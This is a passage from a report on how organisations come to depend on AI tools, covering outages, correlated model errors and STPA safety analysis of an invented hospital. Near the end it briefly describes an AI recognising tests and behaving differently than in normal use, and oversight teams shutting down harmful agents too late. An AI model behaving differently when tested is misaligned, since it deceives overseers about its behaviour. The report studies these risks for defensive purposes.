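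Other results are mixed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, and one by Karny and colleagues that found neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting gain. The paper cautions that the results on mathematics, reading and programming do not by themselves establish durable skill loss. Several of the experiments concern people who are still learning, so they are better evidence for Bainbridge's worry about the next generation than for a decline among experts.

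Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a separate problem from skill loss. A highly skilled clinician may not use those skills when a plausible draft is on the screen. If the hospital removes the tool, this clinician does well, whereas one who has lost the skill does badly. The planted errors that can reveal drift can also reveal automation bias if the tool stays on. But a low catch rate could mean either that clinicians did not check the output or that they checked it and could not recognise the errors, so a hospital also needs to test them without the tool.

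Experiments that take the AI away therefore show little about automation bias. There is limited evidence from surveys, such as one Lee and colleagues published in 2025, in which people said they put less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. But a person may save effort on an output that needed little checking, and *Epistemic Transfer* rightly treats such answers as descriptions of experience rather than proof of lost skill.

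Each problem can make the other worse. Someone who stops checking gets less practice, and so has less reason to think that checking will help.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 a US government order made two AI models unavailable for almost three weeks, longer than the proposed test. Anthropic had launched one of them, Claude Fable 5, for general use three days before the order. The other, Mythos 5, was a related model for selected users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality across its business customers, so it disabled both models for everyone, as McCann (2026) explains in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*.

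Customers had a few hours at most. The software developer Simon Willison ran a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, and his log (2026) shows a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and an error at 9:59. The error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The order did not affect the company's other models.

Some organisations lost less access than others. The cybersecurity company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept an earlier preview version of Mythos, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency was cut off (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). About a week before general access returned on 1 July, the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government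 standoff*).

Very little is on record about how this affected customers. McCann writes of Asian and European businesses locked out for 19 days, but names none that missed a deadline or lost money. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) covers the warnings in Anthropic's share prospectus about harm to Anthropic itself, and gives no figure for customers' losses. Gartner judged the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

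That explanation is plausible. Three days are too few for skills to fade or for a company to cut staff, and most users had an older model to fall back on. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but few organisations may have depended on it yet. The episode is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a model disappeared after two years of use. Companies also have little reason to publish their difficulties, so some harm may have gone unreported.

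Gartner advised affected companies to separate the processes that could switch to another model from those that needed the most advanced one, and warned that the second group might "fail back" to humans. This advice comes close to the test for dependence. Falling back to humans works only if they are still employed, still know how to do the job and have time for it.

The models' return caused a smaller problem, because Anthropic had added a stricter safety filter that McCann expected to divert more routine coding requests to Opus 4.8. A company that had planned to carry on as before would have got back a somewhat different system.

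### When dependence is worth having

Depending on an AI system can still be reasonable. Hospitals depend on electricity, and no one proposes that surgeons regularly practise operating without it. If a system makes the work safer on ordinary days, an organisation that refuses to rely on it accepts more harm on those days in order to be ready for the rare day when the system fails.

Cockpit automation is the usual example. Airline accidents became far rarer in the decades when computers took over more of the flying, although better engines, weather information and crew training also helped. But the automation sometimes fails at a bad moment. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft and never recovered. All 228 people aboard died. Bainbridge had described almost this situation. Airlines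 can keep their autopilots and prepare for such failures by training pilots in simulators.

As a rough estimate, dependence is worthwhile on average if *b* > *f* × *L*, where *b* is the harm that a system prevents each year in normal use, *f* is the number of outages a year, and *L* is the extra harm that an outage causes because the organisation has become dependent. Suppose that a hospital's AI tool prevents 10 serious errors a year but fails for a week once every five years, and that each failure causes 20 extra serious errors because the hospital depends on the tool. The outages cause an average of 4 extra errors a year, fewer than the 10 that the tool prevents, so the hospital is better off relying on it.

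An average is a poor guide if a single outage could do damage that the organisation cannot recover from. The organisation then needs to know whether it can survive losing the system, however rarely that happens. The clinic in the example could handle 648 of its 1,080 weekly appointments by hand. If a quarter of the 1,080 are urgent, it can see all 270 urgent patients and postpone many of the others. This would be unpleasant, but the clinic could survive it if the figures are right, which only a practice withdrawal would confirm. An emergency department cannot postpone its patients, so it would need a much larger reserve.

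The case for accepting dependence is strongest when each system is considered alone. In a week without the scribe, urgent appointments would take about 112 of the nine clinicians' 270 hours, leaving about 158. Suppose that each of the hospital's other five tools would need 60 hours of these clinicians' time if it failed. The remaining hours would cover the failure of one or two of these tools, so the plan for any one of them looks sound. But if three failed in the same week as the scribe, perhaps because they shared a supplier, the clinicians would be 22 hours short even if they saw no routine patients.

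## Shared errors and tight coupling: how separate systems fail together

The invented hospital cannot cope if its scribe and three other tools fail in the same week. Suppose each tool is out for one week every five years, or one week in 260. If the outages are independent, a given set of four tools will fail in the same week about once in 88 million years. If all four run on one supplier's model and stop whenever it does, they will fail together once every five years.

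Even AI tools from different suppliers can fail together. A failure in one may spread to another, or they may be wrong about the same cases because their developers trained them in similar ways.

### Complexity, coupling and slack

Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, classifies systems by their interactive complexity and by how tightly they are coupled. A system is interactively complex to the extent that its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when its parts have so little slack between them that trouble in one quickly reaches the others. In a tightly coupled system, steps must follow promptly and in a fixed order, and operators have few substitutes if a step goes wrong.

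A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. Perrow regarded universities as complex but loosely coupled, since most of their work can wait a week, and dams as tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear plants are both, so a failure there is hard to understand and operators have little time to work it out. Perrow had no unit of measurement for either property, and another analyst could place some of these systems differently.

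A system can also become more tightly coupled without anyone redesigning it. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how this happens in hospitals, and its title is a slang term from nuclear power. A steam boiler is manageable while it holds both water and steam, because the steam cushions changes in pressure. If it fills completely with water, or "goes solid", its behaviour changes abruptly and operators struggle to control it.

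In one American hospital, a surgical team was finishing an operation but had nowhere to send the patient. The recovery room was full, partly because it held someone who belonged in intensive care. The intensive care bed held a patient who was well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed held a man who was ready to go home but waiting for a relative to collect him. If a few beds had been free, the relative's arrival time would not have affected the surgeons. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks.

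Cook and Rasmussen explain why such a state can last. Staff may keep a patient in intensive care longer than necessary to save the bed for someone else, which keeps the hospital full. Managers may also tolerate a full hospital because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

AI tools can push a hospital in this direction. Suppose the invented hospital has 200 beds and usually keeps 20 free. Its staffing and discharge tools work so well that managers feel safe with only 4 free. One morning the discharge tool fails, and 12 patients who should have left by noon stay until evening. With 20 free beds, the hospital could have admitted the next 12 patients on time. With 4, 8 of them have to wait in the emergency department or the recovery room. The tools helped managers remove the slack, and the hospital also came to depend on the discharge tool to get patients out on time.

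Cook and Rasmussen called information technology "a potent form of coupling" in 2005. Their evidence was a descriptive model and a few cases, and they noted that little research existed on the subject. AI also doesn't have to use up spare capacity. The same tools would make the hospital more resilient if managers kept the 20 beds free.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Correlated error, the tendency of two checks to be wrong on the same cases, needs no link between them. Suppose that the hospital uses two AI tools to look for errors in discharge summaries, and each misses a share *p* of them. The correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both tools miss exactly the same errors. The chance that both miss an error is then

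P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The *p*² is the chance that both tools miss an error if their misses are independent. The rest of the formula follows from the definition of correlation as the covariance of the two misses, P(both miss) − *p*², divided by the variance of each, *p*(1 − *p*). For two tools that each miss 5% of errors, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation | Errors that both tools miss | Share of one tool's misses that the other catches |
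|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | none |

A manager who assumes the two tools fail independently expects 25 missed errors in every 10,000. At a correlation of 0.5 there would be about 263, roughly ten times as many. The second tool still catches almost half of what the first one misses, but that is far less protection than the manager expects.

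The hospital could look for tools that differ more or tools that are more accurate. Halving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the share of errors that both tools miss from 2.6% to 1.4%. Halving each tool's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.5 would reduce it to 1.3%.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

The correlation between errors is well above zero for language models, the AI systems behind most of these tools. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did highly accurate models from different companies.

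That 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a value of *ρ*, which depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. Some questions also have one especially tempting wrong option, which could mislead independent people in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, which the paper attributes partly to such options.

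Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *ρ* directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models at that correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

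Kohli estimates that similar panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people because the majority view of the same annotators defined the right answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs can also understate the danger for a larger group. Suppose three checks face four equally common types of error. Each check misses one type that the other two catch, and all three miss the fourth type. Each check then misses half of the errors, and any two both miss a quarter, just as independent checks would. But a quarter of the errors also get past all three, twice the eighth expected if the checks were independent.

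*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similar excess among 67 models on sale in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but that whole range is above the prediction.

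### Monoculture

Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose everything to a single disease. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture." *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) develops a theory of this and shows that it can do harm even under normal conditions.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the second-ranked candidate. If they use separate evaluators who disagree about the best candidate, the second firm gets its own evaluator's first choice.

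Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, yet both hire worse people on average than if neither had used it. The proof requires two conditions, which common models of ranking satisfy. As with the hospital's approvals, each decision is right on its own. The harm disappears if the algorithm is good enough, since a perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates.

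Later work suggests that the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theory also applies most directly to firms that compete for the same people, and a hospital's tools do not compete in this way.

The hospital's more immediate concern is that several of its tools may run on the same model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from the failure of several models with similar training data or designs. A hospital that buys six tools from six vendors could be exposed to both kinds of failure, and it may not know which model each vendor uses.

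### One supplier, many customers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. No AI model caused it. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule defined with 21 input fields, when the company's program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because all the tests and early rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never had to read it. The July update contained a rule that required a particular value there. CrowdStrike's validator, which was designed for 21 inputs, approved the rule, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing one.

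CrowdStrike's new type of rule had passed development tests, a stress test and several real deployments. These seemingly separate checks missed the same problem, so passing all of them gave little more assurance than passing one. The company then sent the update to its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. Technicians had to repair the affected computers by hand.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than two days. The researchers detected the failures by scanning the hospitals' systems over the internet, a method that cannot show whether any patient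 was harmed.

Most American airlines recovered quickly from the same fault, but Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights before returning to normal on 25 July. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages and given customers more control over when they install them. Both changes loosen the coupling by leaving time to stop a bad update before it reaches everyone.

AI services have had overlapping outages with no known link between them. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI confirmed interruptions to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok within a few hours of one another (Tauschek, 2026, *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*). Outside monitoring showed a shorter period of failures in Google's Gemini. Rigsby, in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*, reports that Claude was already having problems when ChatGPT errors rose at about 10:58 a.m.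 Eastern time, and that services were improving by midday.

The companies identified no common cause, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Chance is a more plausible explanation than it may seem. Ookla, a measurement company, counts a day as disrupted when a service receives more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Claude had 39 such days in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. At that rate, a ChatGPT failure on a random day would have had a 43% chance of falling on a bad day for Claude. An overlap within the same few hours is less likely, and Claude's record may have changed by September. But even a coincidental overlap defeats a plan that relies on switching between the two. Ticong (2026) makes this point in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* about businesses that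 keep several providers as a fallback.

### One good system or several

An organisation may do better with one well-maintained system than with several weaker ones. A single check that misses 1% of errors catches more than two checks that each miss 5%, if the correlation between the two checks' misses is above about 0.16. The least correlated pair among Kohli's nine models had a correlation slightly above that, though on a different task.

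Results from voting support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Kohli's best judge also matched or beat the full panel on every task. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats using the best one on tasks with checkable answers. To benefit from this, an organisation needs to know which model is best at its own work, which requires testing them on cases with known answers.

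Other panels did better. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Chen found that a diverse group beat repeated answers from one model if the quality was similar. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their diversity did slightly better under majority vote, giving 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 15.4 for comparable groups that answered as many questions. When at least four of five models had to agree, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

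Voting discards some of the correct answers in a diverse group of models, because several weak models can outvote a strong one. For 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. An organisation can use more of these correct answers by sending every disagreement to a person, who may recognise the right one. This works if the person has time. In the invented hospital, where clinicians are already 27 minutes short each shift, a second tool that raises many false alarms could leave them less time for the errors that matter.

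Buying from a different company does not guarantee different errors. In each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's study, the two models came from different developers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 models whether claims were true and also estimated each model's verdict from its internal activity. By one estimate, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another estimate, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a hospital would learn more by testing two tools on its own cases than by checking whether different companies made them.

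A second system is therefore worth adding as a check if it is about as accurate as the first, misses different errors in such a test, and leaves staff enough time to settle disagreements. Otherwise it mainly adds complexity, since each extra tool, even a protective one like CrowdStrike's software, brings its own updates, connections and ways to fail.

A backup for outages does not have to be as good as the system it replaces. A weaker model is useful during a day-long outage if it does not depend on the same supplier or data centre and staff have practised switching to it. Paper is slower, but a software fault cannot disable it, so the clinic had reason to keep its old note templates.

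## Safety as control: analysing a collection of AI tools with STAMP and STPA

The invented hospital's tools become dangerous together because they share clinicians' time, and perhaps a supplier and the same blind spots. Testing each tool more thoroughly would not reveal this. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson proposed treating safety as a problem of control, by studying how people, machines and organisations keep a system within safe limits. She called her theory STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a procedure that applies the theory to find hazards.

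### Accidents without a broken part

A safety constraint is a condition that must hold for a system to stay safe, for example that aircraft keep a minimum distance apart. A controller is a person, machine or organisation that enforces such a constraint. Controllers influence a process through control actions, such as an instruction to climb, and learn the results through feedback, such as a radar position. Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the state of the process it controls. A thermostat's process model may be a single number, the room temperature, while a person's is a set of beliefs that may be wrong or out of date.

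According to STAMP, accidents result from inadequate control. Either nobody set the right constraint, or the controllers did not enforce it. This can happen because a part breaks, but it can also happen when every part works perfectly.

Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer followed this rule. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

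Every component met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. The plant needed a constraint that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst enters the reactor. The programmers could have enforced it by making the computer always open the water valve before the catalyst valve.

Leveson argues that accidents of this sort come most often from a mismatch between a controller's process model and the real state of the process. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had touchdown sensors in its legs that gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface of Mars.

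Leveson adopts four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to find out the process's current state. The lander's software met only the first three.

### The four steps of STPA

An analyst begins by listing the accidents to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint, so "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". The analyst also writes constraints for what must happen if a hazard occurs. For example, if aircraft do come too close together, this must be detected in time to avoid a collision.

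The next step is to draw the control structure, a map of who or what controls whom. Commands go down the map and feedback comes up. The lines represent authority and information, so a manager and a clinician who have never met can still have a line between them. A line also doesn't mean that the person below will obey. Drawing the map can expose problems, such as a controller who gets no feedback or a person who gets feedback but has no power to act on it.

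In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are control actions that would lead to a hazard in some particular context. Leveson and Thomas illustrate these with an aircraft's automatic brakes. The brake controller might fail to brake after landing, or it might brake during take-off. It might also brake too long after touchdown, or start on time and release the brakes too soon. More generally, a control action can be unsafe in four ways:

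- the controller does not take it when it is needed;
- the controller takes it when doing so is dangerous;
- the controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Leveson and Thomas describe these categories as provably complete. The categories can cover every case partly because the second is broad enough to include braking too weakly or on only one side.

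Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. The controller may have failed physically, followed a bad rule, obeyed an unsafe order from another controller, or acted on a false process model. Some loss scenarios involve no unsafe control action, such as when the brake controller sends the right command but a wiring fault keeps it from reaching the brakes.

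### Mapping the hospital

The accident to prevent in the invented hospital is harm to a patient. The hazard is that a clinician acts on an AI output that nobody has had time to check. This does not always hurt anyone, but it will if the output contains a serious error and no later safeguard catches it. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual components in a hazard, because analysts may then overlook less obvious causes. A stricter wording would name the hospital instead of the clinician: "the hospital uses an AI output in a patient's care before anyone has had time to check it".

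Patient care is at the bottom of the control structure. Clinicians control it by accepting, correcting or rejecting each AI output, and they get feedback from the patient and the patient's record. The six tools are shown beside the clinicians because they supply drafts and alerts rather than orders. They still matter to safety because, as Leveson points out, software that only advises people controls the process indirectly.

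An operations manager, one level up, assigns each shift's work (including which tools clinicians have to check), sets aside time for checking, and calls in extra staff. The manager receives counts of patients seen and outputs signed, along with any incident reports. At the top, a review committee approves and suspends tools. It gets test results from vendors and relies on the manager to report how much spare time clinicians have.

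This gives eight control actions, with three for the clinicians, three for the manager and two for the committee. The analyst considers the four ways each could be unsafe, which makes 32 combinations. The table shows five of the results.

| How the action is unsafe | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The committee does not suspend any tool when clinicians are already skipping checks |
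| Taken when dangerous | The manager assigns clinicians a fourth tool to check when the first three have left them 9 spare minutes |
| Too early | A clinician accepts a discharge summary before comparing its medicines with the patient's record |
| Too late | The manager calls in extra staff after clinicians have signed that day's summaries |
| Stopped too soon | The manager stops setting aside time for checking after a month, when clinicians still need it |

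Each entry lists a controller, a control action and the context that makes the action unsafe. The context must describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes, so the second entry gives 9 minutes, the time left after three tools have each taken 12 minutes out of 45, although the manager may have a different figure in mind.

### The manager who still counts 45 minutes

A competent manager might well assign the fourth tool. Suppose the manager measured clinicians' spare time before the first tool arrived, found 45 minutes, and has used that number ever since. The fourth tool needs 12 minutes of checking, which seems to fit easily. The decision would be sound if the manager's process model were correct.

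To complete the loss scenario, the analyst has to explain why nothing corrected the manager's figure. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a process model can go wrong, and all of them could apply here. For example, the most important feedback may not exist, because nobody measures how much time clinicians have left. Incident reports arrive too late, because they come only after something has gone wrong. The manager may also discount correct feedback, perhaps by taking a clinician's complaint about checking as ordinary grumbling about new software.

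The remaining reason is that feedback can be misleading. The manager's report shows that clinicians signed every output, but they sign outputs they have skimmed as well as those they have read carefully. The number of signatures would therefore look normal even if clinicians had almost stopped checking. A similar fault contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where a control-room indicator showed the electrical signal sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position.

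So the committee approves the fourth tool, the manager assigns it, and clinicians have 9 minutes for a 12-minute job. They sign all of the outputs but only skim some of them. The manager sees nothing unusual, the committee again receives the figure of 45 minutes, and it approves a fifth tool and then a sixth. The manager meets Ashby's conditions of having a goal, the power to act and a model, but has no way to find out the current state.

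Other scenarios lead to the same hazard. The committee may assume that the manager is tracking the total, while the manager assumes that the committee is. Leveson cites research by Jacques Leplat at a steelworks, where a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it. Leplat also found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, although these areas made up only a small part of the plant's activity. In another scenario, the manager makes the right decision and sets aside half an hour for checking, but emergency admissions take up the time.

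The loss scenario suggests two changes above the clinicians in the control structure, since reminding clinicians to check more carefully would not give them more time. Someone must measure clinicians' spare time again before each new tool arrives, and the manager must not assign a tool unless clinicians can check its output in the time the existing tools leave.

A separate STPA of each tool would not have produced this scenario. If the analyst studies the fourth tool alone, the map contains that tool, the clinicians, the manager and the committee. The other three tools are missing, so clinicians appear to have 45 spare minutes and the manager's figure appears correct. Assigning 12 minutes of checking then looks like a safe control action. The analyst could repeat this for all six tools and find nothing wrong.

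An analyst might still note that clinicians could be too busy to check the tool, since Leveson and Thomas mention being busy with another task as a reason for ignoring feedback. That warning would be useful, but it would not explain why the clinicians were busy or give the hospital a reason to look at the manager's figure or limit the number of tools. STPA does not prevent the hospital from drawing the boundary of the analysis in the wrong place, so the hospital has to include every tool that uses the same clinicians' time.

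### Asynchronous evolution

The manager's outdated figure is an example of what Leplat called asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes and nobody makes the necessary changes elsewhere. Leveson made the idea part of STAMP. She distinguishes deliberate changes, which people may design carefully without considering the effects on other parts, from the gradual deterioration of one part of a system that once worked well.

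The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different trajectory from Ariane 4, but its engineers kept Ariane 4's inertial reference software, which measured the rocket's motion. Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight. Pacemaker designers had assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device. Doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children, and the original hazard analysis no longer covered how people used them, even though the device had not changed.

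Asynchronous evolution often accompanies drift, but it can also happen suddenly, when a single decision creates a mismatch between parts. Before the crash of Alaska Airlines flight 261, the manufacturer extended its recommended lubrication interval without the design engineers' knowledge. That mismatch would have been dangerous even without pressure on the airline to cut costs.

AI tools create many opportunities for such mismatches, because a vendor can change a tool after the hospital has approved it. Suppose the scribe's vendor installs a new model that makes fewer spelling mistakes but more often attributes a symptom to the wrong visit. Clinicians who have learned to look for the old mistakes may miss the new ones. The estimate of 12 minutes per shift may also be wrong, since it came from the old version. Before accepting the update, the hospital would need to know who relies on the tool's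 previous behaviour and what they would have to change.

### Applying STPA to loss of control over AI

Researchers have begun to use STPA to study how people could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple loop in which a person controls a system that contains AI. The person learns about the AI's behaviour from monitoring, and might change its instructions, add safeguards or shut it down. Barrett and colleagues describe ways control could fail at each part of this loop, which analysts can use as prompts when they write loss scenarios for a particular system.

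Several prompts concern the person's process model. The person may overestimate the AI and rely on it for work beyond its abilities, or may trust good test results when the AI recognised the test and behaved differently than it would in normal use. Other prompts concern the rules for stepping in. For example, officials may relax a safety rule after a period without accidents, although the lack of accidents may only have been luck.

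Another prompt connects STPA with dependence. People may know they should take an AI system offline but refuse because they need it. The clinic that could handle only 648 of its 1,080 weekly appointments without a scribe would face this choice. Its manager could have an accurate process model, know that clinicians were skipping checks, and still keep the scribe running. The clinic would need enough spare capacity to make switching off the scribe realistic, which better feedback would not provide.

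In a section on graduated degradation, Barrett and colleagues argue that a control system can become inadequate well before anyone loses control. People grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, and their process models fall behind changes in the system. As in Rasmussen's account of drift, weaknesses accumulate until an event exposes them. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits of whether controls still work, and a formal review of every change to the system. In the hospital, either could have revealed that clinicians had 9 spare minutes rather than 45.

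This section is brief and relies mainly on Leveson's earlier work. It gives no way to measure how far a control system has degraded or to estimate when it will fail.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only the period when a system is in operation. It leaves out management layers, interactions between separate AI-containing systems, and people who use AI to help them exercise control. The hospital's problem involves all three. A manager made the unsafe decision, the tools affected one another through the clinicians' time, and the clinicians relied on AI drafts to make their own decisions. The prompts could help the hospital analyse one tool, but they do not yet cover a collection. The researchers also did not compare their approach with others, and they do not promise that it finds every hazard. They demonstrated it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that used AI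 to monitor chats for bomb threats, and they themselves judged that the framework was easy to apply.

Carlucci and colleagues, one of whom also belonged to that team, used STPA to study AI coding agents. One unsafe control action they identified is the oversight team shutting down an agent only after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because an alert sat in a queue, or because the team recognised the problem but had to follow a slow procedure before acting. Neither requires a faulty component. The analysis relies on public documents and does not show that such delays occur at any company.

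### Tests of STPA against other methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all of the many evaluations comparing STPA with older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found, as well as many others. They say it also took much less time and money. As evidence, they cite presentations at MIT's own workshops on STPA.

Independent evidence supports part of this. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. The students used STPA, fault trees and FMEA to identify safety requirements for software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They found a larger number of distinct requirements with STPA than with the other two methods, but STPA took longer. The methods did not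 differ significantly in how easy the students found them to understand or use.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that STPA finds more requirements but contradicts the claim that it takes less time, at least for beginners. Experienced analysts may work faster. A longer list of requirements is not necessarily better, since some requirements prevent more harm than others. The students also analysed the software of single technical systems, so the results do not show how well STPA works on a hospital with managers, committees and several tools.

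*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme, compared STPA with three other whole-system methods, including FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in linked activities combine. Four analysts each applied one method to the same hypothetical workplace, and the researchers compared the results with a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But each method had only one analyst, so STPA may have done well because its analyst was the best of the four. The benchmark was also based on someone's analysis rather than on a record of actual accidents.

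### Differences between analysts

Two careful analysts can apply STPA to the same hospital and get different results. One might analyse only the hospital, while the other might include the vendors, whose updates change how long checking takes. Only the second would find that a vendor can make the manager's figures wrong without the manager knowing. Limited research suggests that even a single analyst who repeats an STPA may not closely reproduce the earlier result.

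Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards, but say methods like STPA are meant "to make those judgements auditable rather than to eliminate them". The analysis links every unsafe control action to a hazard, and every hazard to an accident, so a critic can see which assumption to dispute. For example, a clinician reading the hospital's analysis could object that nobody has 45 spare minutes on a Monday.

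This is a good reply for a hospital that wants to improve its own safety, if someone who knows the work reads the analysis. It is less helpful to a regulator comparing two hospitals, because a shorter list of hazards might mean a safer hospital or a less thorough analyst. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) presents a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. This method may make results more consistent, but the analyst still has to decide where the system ends.

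### A map that goes out of date

A control structure also describes a system at one moment. The hospital added six tools in three years, an average of one every six months, so a map from the end of the first year would show only two. If the hospital still relied on that map two years later, the analysis itself would be an example of asynchronous evolution, because the hospital would have added tools without updating the map.

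STPA's developers partly anticipated this. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) includes a step for considering how controls degrade over time, and Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to record their assumptions and revise earlier results as they learn more. The hospital could write down that its analysis assumes four tools, 12 minutes of checking for each and 45 spare minutes, and repeat the analysis whenever one of these changes. This takes staff time, and managers under pressure may put it off. To make the analysis harder to skip, the approval process could require an updated map before the committee considers another tool.

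### No probabilities

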